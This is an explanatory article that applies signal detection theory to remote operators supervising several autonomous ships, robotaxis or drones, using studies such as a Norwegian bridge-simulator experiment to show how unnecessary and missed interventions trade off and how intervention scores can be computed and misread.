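# False alarms and missed interventions when one operator supervises several autonomous vehicles or vessels

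## What the operator decides, and the two ways to get it wrong

Self-driving taxis, cargo ships that steer themselves and military drones mostly run with nobody at the controls, but the companies and armed forces that run them keep a person available for situations the software cannot resolve. Each vehicle needs that person only occasionally, so one person can serve several. Engineers call this supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides the supervisor's work into planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the results.

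The supervisor, or operator, can err by intervening when the machine was coping or by failing to intervene in time when it was not. An operator who tries hard to avoid one of these errors usually makes more of the other.

The American robotaxi (driverless taxi) company Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The European research project MUNIN envisaged one operator ashore for six vessels on the open ocean, according to Porathe's *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023).

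### A ship on a chart, a question from a taxi

A shore operator sits in a remote operation centre with several ships on a chart display. She uploads each ship's voyage plan, watches its progress, and can change the plan, course or speed. For long stretches she has little to do. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness) describes a Norwegian design from July 2026 in which the screens show only the most critical information about each ship, so that one crew can watch several. When a ship runs into difficulty, the screens switch to a full view.

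Porathe sketches what such a moment might look like. A chime sounds, and a display shows another vessel approaching on the port bow, the collision rule that applies, the manoeuvre the ship's software proposes, and a countdown to when the software will carry it out. The operator can let the countdown run out, click on an alternative or, as a last resort, take manual control. This is level six on the ten-step scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce, where the human has a limited time to veto an action before the machine performs it. Doing nothing is also a decision, because the ship then carries out the proposed manoeuvre.

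A robotaxi's remote assistant advises the driving software, which can reject the advice. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to a construction site with an odd arrangement of traffic cones and sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. The agent looks at live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo reports that it resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

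Other companies work in much the same way. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 inquiry into seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that remote assistants give guidance, approvals and clarifications and generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. But Tesla told the senator that its assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

The ship operator monitors, while the taxi assistant answers requests. Waymo stresses that its assistants do not continuously watch any vehicles. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) makes the same distinction within shipping. A "backup" operator judges from the incoming information whether to take control, while a "passive" operator stays on standby until the system requests help.

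It also matters whether the automation or the operator notices the problem. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) call it a handover when the automation detects a critical event and passes control to the operator, and a takeover when the operator detects the event and takes control unasked. An operator who monitors will encounter both. A service that only answers requests has no takeovers, and it has handovers only in a loose sense, since a Waymo agent is asked a question but is never given control of the vehicle.

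The arrangement determines which errors the operator can make. Someone who monitors can make all of them: interfere with a ship that was managing well, misjudge an alert, or not be watching when a ship heads for a shoal without raising an alert. A remote assistant cannot make that last mistake. If a car drives into trouble without sending a request, that is a missed alert, and it is the machine's error. The assistant can still intervene needlessly, by redirecting a car that was about to resolve the problem itself, or answer too late or wrongly. A wrong answer that lets a car proceed when it should have waited is a missed intervention, even though the assistant responded. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a stopped Waymo car sent a question about whether a school bus had active signals, the agent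 replied "No", and the car drove past the bus.

An error-free record for the assistants is weak evidence that a request-only service is safe, because they never see the cases in which a car failed to request help.

### The four outcomes

Suppose we know whether the operator should have intervened in each case, although this is hard to determine. The operator either intervened in time or did not, so there are four possible outcomes.

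| | Case needs intervention | Case needs none |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator intervenes in time** | Hit | Unnecessary intervention |
| **Operator does not, or acts too late** | Missed intervention | Correct restraint |

An operator's correct decisions not to intervene are easy to forget, because nothing happens. But Porathe thinks that a mature autonomous ship must run under automatic control 99 per cent of the time, and if so, most of the operator's job is deciding not to intervene.

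Zhang and colleagues list three unsafe forms of the decision to take control: taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over, and taking over at the wrong time. The table has no separate cell for bad timing. An intervention that comes too late to help counts as missed. One that comes too early is harder to classify. "Unnecessary" seems the wrong word if the ship would have needed help ten minutes later anyway, but that depends on where the case is taken to begin and end.

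Two rates summarise the table. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of cases that needed intervention. The false-alarm rate is the number of unnecessary interventions divided by the number of cases that needed none. It can be very different from the share of interventions that were unnecessary. If an operator intervenes ten times, five of them unnecessarily, and 500 cases needed no intervention, her false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, even though half of her interventions were unnecessary.

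The term "false alarm" is confusing because it has three meanings. People who design alarms use it for an alert sent when nothing was wrong. Psychologists would also use it for an operator's needless intervention. Both uses are legitimate because the underlying theory covers any yes-or-no judgment, and here there are two in sequence, first whether the software alerts and then whether the operator acts. Zhang and colleagues use the term for an operator's acceptance of an unsuitable plan from the system. An operator who accepts a bad plan has failed to intervene, so their "false alarm" is what the table calls a missed intervention.

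From here on, a *false alert* is one the machine sends when no help is needed, and a *missed alert* is its failure to send one when help is needed. The operator's errors are *unnecessary interventions* and *missed interventions*. "False-alarm rate" is kept because it is the standard term, and it refers to the operator unless the text explicitly applies it to an alert system.

### Evidence and a cut-off

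Signal detection theory explains exactly why fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, including medical diagnosis, lie detection and jury verdicts.

When one of the shore operator's ships encounters another vessel, she judges how badly the encounter is going from the distance between the ships, their speeds, and whether the proposed manoeuvre looks sensible. We can treat her judgement as a single number, with higher meaning worse. Encounters that need her to intervene will score higher on average than those that don't, but scores vary within both groups. A harmless crossing can look alarming on a chart, and a dangerous one can look routine.

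The operator's impression scores form two overlapping bell curves when plotted by frequency, with cases that need no intervention on the left and cases that do on the right. She intervenes whenever the score exceeds some cut-off. Her hit rate is the share of the right-hand curve above the cut-off, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the left-hand curve above it.

Moving the cut-off to the left makes her intervene in more of the cases that need it, but also in more of those that don't. Moving it to the right reduces both. As long as the curves overlap, no position eliminates both errors. Stanislaw and Todorov say that the only way to raise the hit rate while reducing the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap. For an operator, that would mean something like better information, more time to look, or more skill in reading what is there.

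The arithmetic is short. Choose units in which each curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the left-hand curve has its mean at 0. Let d′ ("d-prime") be the mean of the right-hand curve, and *k* the position of the cut-off. Let *z* be the function that turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations on the normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.9332) = 1.5. Spreadsheets have it built in. Then *z*(hit rate) = d′ − *k*, and *z*(false-alarm rate) = −*k*. Subtracting one from the other makes the cut-off disappear:

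d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

This is *discriminability*, the distance between the two curves. At zero the operator cannot tell the cases apart at all. Averaging the same two *z* values and reversing the sign gives the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, *k* − d′/2:

c = −½[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

This is the *criterion*, the operator's readiness to act. A negative c means that she acts on little evidence, a positive c that she waits for strong evidence. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which swaps the two meanings, so it is worth checking before comparing figures from different papers.)

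Stanislaw and Todorov work through a case with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. Give those figures to an eager operator, and set beside her a reluctant colleague with the mirror image:

| | Hit rate | *z* | False-alarm rate | *z* | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager operator | 0.9332 | 1.5 | 0.3085 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Reluctant operator | 0.6915 | 0.5 | 0.0668 | −1.5 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

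In 100 encounters that need intervention and 100 that do not, the eager operator misses about 7 and intervenes needlessly in about 31, while the reluctant operator misses about 31 and intervenes needlessly in about 7. Both are equally good at telling the cases apart. Which operator is preferable depends on how harmful each error is and how often intervention is needed, neither of which d′ measures.

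Another operator might also intervene in 93 of the 100 cases that need it, but interfere in 69 of the 100 harmless ones. His hit rate would match the eager operator's, but his d′ would be 1.0, half of hers.

The distinction between criterion and discriminability affects which remedies will work. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, and that this finding has led to remedies that would fail if declining discriminability were the cause. An operator whose hit rate falls towards the end of a watch might have the same problem. If so, the remedy needs to correct her readiness to act, which sharper cameras would not do.

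The formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded ratings, such as how sure the operator was, rather than yes-or-no decisions. Where the assumptions fail, d′ changes even if only the operator's eagerness to intervene has changed, so a difference in readiness can be mistaken for a difference in skill. This may be a problem with vehicles, because needed interventions probably range from obvious to barely visible, which would make the right-hand curve wider. That is a reason to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate alongside d′ and c.

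### What changes with several vehicles

So far we have assumed that the operator judges one case before moving on to the next. That is roughly right for a single ship, but with six ships the cases overlap, and several can need her attention at once.

According to Porathe, an officer on a ship's bridge who has followed a situation as it developed may be ready to act within seconds, while a shore operator who has been busy with another vessel for some time more likely needs minutes. An operator who attends to one ship is therefore less ready to act on the others, both during that time and for the minutes it then takes to catch up on them.

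Suppose the operator takes control of a ship and spends five minutes steering it round a fishing boat that it would have cleared unaided. Meanwhile, another of her ships develops a problem that she must deal with within two minutes, and she doesn't look at it in time. Scoring each ship separately would record one unnecessary intervention and one missed intervention, but would not show that the first caused the second. A high d′ would not have helped her with the second ship, because she never saw the evidence. The same thing can happen in a pool of remote assistants, where an agent busy with a car that needed no help is unavailable to a car that does.

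This means the simple trade-off between the two curves no longer holds when one operator supervises several vehicles. With one vehicle, lowering the cut-off can only raise the hit rate, though it also leads to more needless interventions. With several, a low enough cut-off can reduce the hit rate as well, because while the operator is intervening needlessly on one vehicle, another may need help and not get it.

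Research supports the premise that operators have too little attention to go around. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to find and fire on targets, manage or remotely drive a ground robot, and answer messages, all at the same time. Their performance fell under the load, while robots with some autonomy let them concentrate on the hard tasks and step in only when necessary. For ships, *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* (Ramos, Utne and Mosleh, 2018) found that information overload is among the four factors that authors raise most often. It cites an industry white paper for the view that overload arises particularly when one operator monitors several vessels at once.

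Zhang and colleagues describe one operator supervising six ships by spending about ten minutes on each, so that every ship is inspected once an hour. A ship could then go fifty minutes without anyone looking at it. The operator will learn of trouble that starts and ends within that gap only if the ship sends an alert, which makes her job fairly close to the taxi assistant's. As the number of vehicles grows, the work shifts from monitoring to answering requests, and more of the missed interventions will begin as missed alerts.

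Designers have anticipated this problem. MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator applied to open ocean with little traffic. In complex waters an operator would supervise fewer, and during mooring probably just one. In the arrangement Krogness describes, another crew takes over responsibility if several ships run into difficulty at the same time. That relieves the first crew, though the second presumably needs time to understand the situation.

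Actual practice is more cautious than the six-ship concept. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that one Norwegian shore centre had approval for one vessel in July 2025, went to two per operator that October, and began a trial with three in February 2026. The ships in that trial still had crews on the bridge.

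## Deciding which interventions were needed, and scoring them

Norway's public roads administration plans to run automated ferries, monitored from shore, on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing. According to Ocean Autonomy's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?*, the contract requires a log of every manual override. From 2027, at least 10 per cent of departures must run without human intervention, rising to 80 per cent by 2034. Missing the automation targets can cost the ferry operator up to 240 million kroner.

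Such a log shows how often someone took control, but not how often someone should have. It gains one entry whether a captain takes over to avoid hitting the quay or because the ferry seems slow, and none when a captain should have taken over but didn't. To calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, somebody has to decide, case by case, whether an intervention was needed.

### From a stretch of supervision to a list of cases

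The unit of scoring is a judged case, meaning one situation on one vehicle, with a beginning and an end. For a ship, a case might run from when the software detects a possible conflict with another vessel until the two are past and clear. For a taxi assistant, each request is a case. The analyst should write down these boundaries before looking at the operator's actions. Otherwise, the analyst could too easily extend a case to include an early intervention or shorten it to exclude one.

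The time window for an intervention opens at the first sign of trouble or at the alert, and closes at the last moment when acting still helps. Windows in ship simulators have typically been short. Veitch and colleagues gave their participants 20 or 60 seconds. A longer window gives the operator more time to think, but the software must then predict the traffic further ahead, which makes its warnings less accurate. The closing moment has to be based on how the vehicle handles. If a ship needs a minute to turn, for example, the window must close at least a minute before the ship reaches the point of danger.

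Several experts, working separately, then label each case as needing an intervention or not. Each gets all the relevant information, including a replay. Suppose three experts are each right nine times in ten and their mistakes are unrelated. They will all agree in 73 per cent of cases, and they will all be wrong in about one in 730 of those. Experts who learned the same habits, or who all know how the encounter ended, make related mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right.

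The analyst drops the cases on which the experts disagree. For instance, reasonable navigators will differ about whether a slight change of speed was necessary or only desirable. Dropping such cases keeps arbitrary labels out of the score, but it also makes the test easier than the job, because most of the dropped cases are ambiguous. The analyst should report how many cases were dropped.

Filtering can remove much of the data. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) began with 16,446 video clips of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems and kept 6,206. It excluded planned manoeuvres, such as turns and lane changes, and clips in which the road situation was unclear. Its reviewers only had to decide what kind of takeover each clip showed, which is easier than deciding whether the car needed one.

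In a simulator, every operator can face the same cases. An autonomous ship with a fixed plan does the same thing in every run until someone intervenes, so differences in the decisions come from the operators. If they were steering by hand, each would create a different traffic situation within a few minutes. Researchers then only have to sort the runs into hits, missed interventions, unnecessary interventions and correct restraints, and count them.

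### Seven officers on a simulated fjord

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes a Norwegian experiment that fits this procedure well. Seven deck officers in training, each with at least two years at sea, used a full-scale bridge simulator. The researchers told them they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships. They would know each ship's position but not the details of its situation, and a ship would raise a red flag to request that a navigator check its intended actions.

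Each officer went through eight encounters in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The encounters came from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings in Storfjorden, in north-western Norway. The officer's ship was an 80-metre container vessel crossing the ferry route. When called, the officer came to the bridge and found an electronic chart showing the ship's planned route, with any proposed change of course as a dotted red line. The manoeuvre would begin one to two minutes after the call unless the officer intervened.

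An experienced navigator, not navigation software, had drawn the manoeuvres shown by the red line in advance. The autopilot followed them, though the officers did not know this. Three independent experts assessed the manoeuvres, and the researchers compared the experts' judgement with what the officers did.

In four of the eight encounters, the proposed manoeuvre was sub-optimal and the officer should preferably have departed from it. Madsen and colleagues point out that none of the four manoeuvres would have caused a collision, so "needed" meant, at least in part, that a better manoeuvre was available. If an intervention were needed only when the ships would otherwise collide, no encounter would have needed one and the hit rate would be undefined. Anyone quoting a hit rate should therefore say which standard the experts applied.

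The officers differed in how often they intervened. Officer 1 did so in seven of the eight encounters and officer 4 in only two. Across all 56 runs, the hit rate, the specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) and the accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right) were identical. This was a coincidence that arose because there were as many missed interventions as unnecessary ones, and as many hits as correct decisions not to intervene. These counts can match only if half the runs needed an intervention, which is consistent with four of the eight encounters needing one.

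The shared figure was no higher than 75 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin. Five officers intervened needlessly in scenario 5, and officer 1 did so in at least two other encounters, so at least 7 of the 28 runs that needed no intervention got one.

Performance depended heavily on the encounter. All seven officers intervened in Scenario 8, which required it, but five of the seven also intervened in Scenario 5, which did not. In Scenario 5, a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship even though the collision regulations required the cruise ship to give way, so an officer who expected everyone to follow the rules would have misread the traffic. Two of the five unnecessary interventions brought the ship uncomfortably near another vessel, which is known as a close-quarters situation. In later interviews, the officers who had made these two interventions were unaware of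 this and thought they had handled the encounter adequately.

An unnecessary intervention can waste effort, but it can also create danger, as a missed one can. In scenario 5, the ship was safer without intervention.

The researchers also asked the officers how easy it had been to understand how the system arrived at its suggestions. Their ratings ranged from 21 to 78 out of 100, with a mean of 59, and showed no clear relation to how often an officer intervened or how often the officer was right. This is weak evidence, because with seven people a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Still, it doesn't support using operators' own reports of whether they understand the system to measure how well they supervise it.

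The experiment leaves out problems that the operator never notices, which are a large source of missed interventions. Although the scenario involved eight ships, every officer was called to every encounter and had nothing else to do. The scores therefore measure only judgement after a call.

### How little eight cases can establish

Officer 1 intervened in all four encounters that needed it and in three of the four that did not. That is a hit rate of 100 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 75 per cent and an accuracy of 62.5 per cent.

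These figures do not yet give a d′ (how well the officer tells the two kinds of case apart) or a c (readiness to act), because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual repair is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each of the four cells of the table. In the form that the documentation of the software package sdt-metrics gives for hits:

corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (hits + missed interventions + 1)

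The false-alarm rate gets the same treatment. For officer 1 the corrected rates are 4.5/5 = 0.90 and 3.5/5 = 0.70. Then

d′ = *z*(0.90) − *z*(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76

c = −½(1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90

So officer 1 looks very ready to act and not very good at telling the encounters apart.

The choice of correction matters with so few cases. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, Hautus (1995) used simulations to compare the log-linear rule with a common alternative that adjusts only proportions of 0 or 1, by 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the proportion. The log-linear rule was less biased and, when it erred, always underestimated d′. In *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, Brown and White recommend adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count when more trials can't be run. Officer 1's eight decisions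 give a d′ of 0.48 under the 1/(2N) rule, 0.76 with 0.5 added and 1.00 with 0.25 added.

A single different decision by officer 1 would change d′ even more. The log-linear d′ would be 0 if the officer had also intervened in the eighth encounter, and 1.28 if the officer had left one more harmless encounter alone.

An officer with no judgement, who left one encounter alone at random and intervened in the other seven, would get exactly officer 1's score half the time, because half of the encounters needed no intervention. So the score is hardly evidence that officer 1 could tell the encounters apart. At the 95 per cent confidence level, four hits out of four are compatible with a true hit rate as low as 40 per cent, and three needless interventions out of four are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent.

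Readiness to act is somewhat easier to estimate, because all eight decisions bear on it. One officer intervened seven times and officer 4 twice, which is a large difference even allowing for their being the extremes of a group of seven.

The correction also limits how high the score can go. A perfect officer in this test would get corrected rates of 0.90 and 0.10, for a d′ of 2.56. With fifty cases of each kind, the d′ would be 4.67. So corrected d′ values from tests of different lengths are not comparable near the top of the range.

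Pooling the officers' responses gives a larger sample but can understate d′. The eager and reluctant operators introduced earlier both have a d′ of 2.0, but averaging their hit rates and their false-alarm rates gives a pooled d′ of only 1.77, because pooling treats a difference in readiness to intervene as difficulty telling the cases apart. It is better to calculate d′ for each person and then average. Pooling also does not add new situations. The 28 runs that needed an intervention were seven repetitions of the same four situations, and four others might have given quite different results.

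### When the count is right and the score is misleading

Accuracy is the easiest score to explain, but it is close to useless in live service. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 encounters need an intervention. An operator who never intervenes is 99 per cent accurate, while one who catches 9 of the 10 and intervenes needlessly 50 times looks worse, at 94.9 per cent. *Signal Detection Theory*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that even when the two kinds of case are equally common, accuracy mixes how well people tell them apart with how readily they intervene. Officer 1 was 62.5 per cent accurate in a test where half the cases needed an intervention. The same behaviour would be about 26 per cent accurate if one case in a hundred needed one.

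A score sheet with a single box for "intervened" counts late interventions as hits. The Norwegian researchers avoided this by recording the time of each intervention and requiring it to come "in due time". Recording how many seconds were left is better still, because it distinguishes an operator who acts a minute early from one who acts just before the deadline.

Danger can persist after an operator acts. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 cases in which a car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver-assistance system disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the previous five. The conflicts took a median of about 2.1 seconds to resolve. These drivers were in the car, with the road in front of them. A remote operator's deadline must also allow for the connection delay and,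 at sea, for the ship's slow response.

Which moment the log records also matters. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system registered as disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, but the gap between deciding and taking over could be much longer at a remote station where the operator must confirm a transfer of control.

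In hindsight, experts who have seen how an encounter ended may think the danger, or the lack of it, was obvious. *InterScenes* (2026), a dataset of interactions between automated cars and other road users, shows how this can be unfair to the person who acted. Takeovers generally happened with less space and, where it could be calculated, a shorter time to collision. But some happened when the physical risk was low, and in one of these the driver explained in an interview that they took over because of how the situation was about to develop. A reviewer who saw only the recorded positions and speeds would probably label that takeover unnecessary.

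One remedy is to ask the experts twice. The replay is first stopped at the deadline, and they say whether the operator should intervene on the information available so far. They then watch the rest and say whether the machine would have handled the situation without help. The first answer is the fair one to judge the operator by, and the second is used to judge the machine. Where the two differ, the operator may have made a sensible decision that turned out to be wrong.

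**Interventions that change the outcome.** Once an operator takes control, nobody sees what the machine would have done. If the other ship passes at a safe distance, that may be because of the operator, or it might have passed safely anyway. Intervention caused the two close-quarters situations in scenario 5, but a reviewer who saw only the recording would find a ship dangerously near another and an officer at the controls, and might well conclude that the intervention had been needed.

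In a simulator, the analyst can check whether an intervention was needed by running the encounter again with nobody intervening. In live service, the analyst can only compare similar episodes. Wang and Zhou compared episodes in which a driver took over with episodes from the same drives in which the assistance stayed on. In both groups, the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, and the starting speeds were similar. Their main analysis has 1,887 episodes, of which 308 ended in a disengagement. The other episodes show what usually happens when the driver leaves the system on, but not what would have happened in any one of the 308 if the driver had not taken over.

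Several officers who intervened unnecessarily said that they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible. They accepted the machine's plan but didn't want to wait for it. One officer intervened after only 15 seconds. Such an intervention is scored as unnecessary, but it is poor evidence that the officer misjudged the encounter.

Drivers on the road also intervene for reasons other than danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes mandatory takeovers, which the system's design requires, from voluntary ones. It cites a study of everyday driving in which most driver-initiated takeovers were voluntary adjustments to suit the driver's own wishes, in situations unrelated to traffic. If remote operators behave the same way, a raw count of unnecessary interventions will overstate how often they misread danger.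 Interventions made for speed or preference should be reported separately but still included in the total, because they occupy the operator just as much as the others.

An operator can also intervene correctly for the wrong reason. In one of the four sub-optimal encounters, two ships approached from starboard, and the proposed route appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. In fact, it would have passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. An officer who intervened because he misread the route would still be scored as a hit. This is why the researchers interviewed every participant about their reasons. A test that only logs control inputs can't distinguish a hit based on a misreading from one based on a correct reading.

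The hit rate measures whether the operator decided to step in when needed, not how well they then handled the situation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in, and intervention as a separate process of planning and action. The operator's actions after stepping in need their own measure, such as the closest distance to another vessel.

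### When there are no cases to count

An operator who supervises six ships for eight hours may intervene needlessly three times. That number can't be converted into a false-alarm rate, because most of the watch contained no distinct cases to count.

If the watch is cut into equal slices, the false-alarm rate depends on an arbitrary choice of slice length. Six ships supervised for eight hours give 48 vehicle-hours, which is 288 ten-minute slices or 2,880 one-minute slices. Three unnecessary interventions give a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent with ten-minute slices and 0.1 per cent with one-minute slices. If the operator's hit rate is 80 per cent, the same performance gives a d′ of 3.15 with the longer slices and 3.92 with the shorter ones.

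Reporting unnecessary interventions per vehicle-hour (3 divided by 48, or one every 16 vehicle-hours) is more honest here than reporting a false-alarm rate. *AURA* (2026), which studies people and software sharing control in urban navigation, uses a similar measure, the number of takeovers divided by total duration. When one operator supervises several vehicles, the duration should be the sum of the time each vehicle spent running automatically. If the rate were divided by the operator's hours, adding a ship would raise it even if the operator treated each ship as before.

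An operator could improve this rate by keeping control for longer. In *AURA*'s simulated tests, takeovers became less frequent when each one lasted longer, because a person already in control handled situations that would otherwise have triggered new takeovers. *AURA* also reports the share of time under human control, which would reveal this effect.

Under continuous monitoring, the hit rate is easier to measure than the false-alarm rate, because situations that need help can still be counted, provided that somebody looks for the ones in which the operator did nothing. But d′ and c can't be calculated without a false-alarm rate. Where the work divides naturally into encounters or requests, it is worth scoring those as cases and keeping the hourly rate for everything in between.

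### Better judgement or greater readiness

A control centre might find that operators intervene in 93 per cent of the cases that need it with a new display, up from 69 per cent with the old one. If the false-alarm rate has also risen, from 7 to 31 per cent, the higher intervention rate alone does not show that the new display is better.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. An operator with a given readiness to act is one point on the graph. If she becomes readier to act and her judgement stays the same, the point moves up and to the right along a curve. If her judgement improves, the point moves to a higher curve. An operator who cannot tell at all which cases need intervention falls on the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

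For the standard model with two equally wide bell curves, these are the hit rates on two such curves:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d′ = 1 | Hit rate if d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 64% |
| 10% | 39% | 76% |
| 20% | 56% | 88% |
| 30% | 68% | 93% |

The results for the old and new displays both lie on the curve for d′ = 2, and they match those of the reluctant and eager operators in the earlier example. The centre could probably have got the same change by telling its staff to step in sooner. A display that raised the hit rate to 87 per cent and left the false-alarm rate at 7 per cent would be a real improvement, because it would raise d′ to about 2.6.

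One point per display is enough for this comparison only if the standard model holds. To trace the curve, the tester needs results from the same operators at several levels of readiness to intervene. The easiest way to get them is to stop the simulator just before the deadline and ask the operators to rate from 1 to 6 how sure they are that an intervention is needed. Counting only the sixes as interventions gives one point on the graph, counting fives and sixes gives another, and so on, for five points in all. The tester can also use these ratings to check the assumption of equal width.

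The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen case that needed help got a higher rating than a randomly chosen case that did not. It is 0.5 for guessing, 0.76 for a d′ of 1 and 0.92 for a d′ of 2. It can also be used to score software. Wang and Zhou's model of when drivers would disengage their assistance systems had an area of 0.765. However, the model was scored on predicting what drivers did, so correctly predicting an unnecessary takeover counted as much as correctly predicting a needed one.

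A curve measured by showing operators one case at a time leaves out the interventions they miss because they are busy with another vehicle. A test with several vehicles should therefore also record whether the operator opened or looked at the vehicle's display before the deadline. Otherwise, a missed intervention on a ship the operator studied for a minute is scored the same as one on a ship she never looked at, although the two call for different remedies.

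## Choosing how readily the operator should step in

To choose a point on an operator's ROC curve, a control centre must know how often cases need intervention and how much more harm a missed intervention does than an unnecessary one.

### The best cut-off for a single case

Suppose the shore operator is looking at one encounter and, from everything on her screens, puts the probability that the ship needs her at *q*. Let *M* be the loss from a missed intervention and *U* the loss from an unnecessary one, and assume for now that correct decisions lead to no loss. The average loss is *q* × *M* if she leaves the ship alone and (1 − *q*) × *U* if she steps in. She should therefore step in when the odds that the ship needs her, *q*/(1 − *q*), are greater than *U*/*M*.

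Those odds depend partly on the base rate, *p*, which is the share of all judged cases that need intervention, and partly on what she sees. The likelihood ratio expresses what she sees as a number. It is the height of the right-hand bell curve at her impression score, divided by the height of the left-hand curve. A ratio of 10 means that an encounter that needs her is ten times as likely to give her this impression as one that does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the ship needs her are *p*/(1 − *p*) times the likelihood ratio. She should therefore step in when the likelihood ratio exceeds

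β* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*U*/*M*)

With two equally wide normal curves, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is zero midway between them and rises by d′ for each unit of the score. That gives the best criterion:

c = ln β*/d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) presents both formulas for researchers who study anxiety and mood disorders, but the formulas apply to any repeated yes-or-no judgement.

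Suppose 1 case in 100 needs intervention and the operator has a d′ of 2. If a miss is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, β* is 99/200, or about 0.50, and the best c is about −0.35. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, β* is 99/50, or 1.98.

| | Miss 200 times as costly | Miss 50 times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| β* | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| Best c | −0.35 | +0.34 |
| Hit rate | 91.2% | 74.5% |
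| False-alarm rate | 25.8% | 9.0% |
| Missed interventions per 1,000 cases | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Unnecessary interventions per 1,000 cases | 256 | 89 |
| Share of interventions that were needed | 3% | 8% |

In the left-hand column, an operator who steps in as readily as she should makes 28 unnecessary interventions for every needed one. A manager who saw only the intervention log would probably make the mistake of telling her to intervene less often.

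The left-hand column looks extreme because its break-even point is below the base rate. When a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, stepping in is the better choice once the chance of trouble passes 1 in 201, or about 0.5 per cent. The base rate is 1 per cent, so the operator needs reassuring evidence to leave the ship alone. When a miss is 50 times as bad, the break-even point is about 2 per cent, and she needs some sign of trouble before she acts.

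Nobody knows the ratio *M*/*U* exactly, but an estimate within a factor of two is usually good enough. If the true ratio is 200, the best cut-off leads to a loss equivalent to about 432 unnecessary interventions per 1,000 cases. A control centre that chose its cut-off assuming a ratio of 100 would lose about 474, only 10 per cent more. Assuming a ratio of 50, a quarter of the true value, would raise the loss to about 599, which is 39 per cent more than the best cut-off.

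The base rate must cover the same cases the operator judges. Suppose the software sends her only selected encounters, one in five of which needs help. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, β* is 4/200, or 0.02, so she should step in unless the evidence against it is very strong. A centre that instead uses the base rate for all encounters will make its operators much too reluctant to act on alerts.

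Operators can't set c directly, but a centre can compare how often they step in with how often they should. According to the two columns, they should step in on about 26 and 10 per cent of all judged cases, respectively. If the centre believes the left-hand column describes its service and its operators step in on 2 per cent of cases, they are almost certainly too reluctant.

### What an unnecessary intervention costs

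A needless intervention in a robotaxi's trip usually delays the passenger and, if an assistant has told the car to wait, anyone behind it. On a narrow street, a waiting car can block the road. A drone that an operator recalls needlessly leaves part of its search undone, and a needless intervention on a ship wastes time and fuel.

On the Lavik–Oppedal crossing, contract penalties for missing automation targets raise *U* for the ferry company without raising the harm to anyone on board. The cut-off that is best for the company therefore has the operator step in less readily than the one that is best for the passengers.

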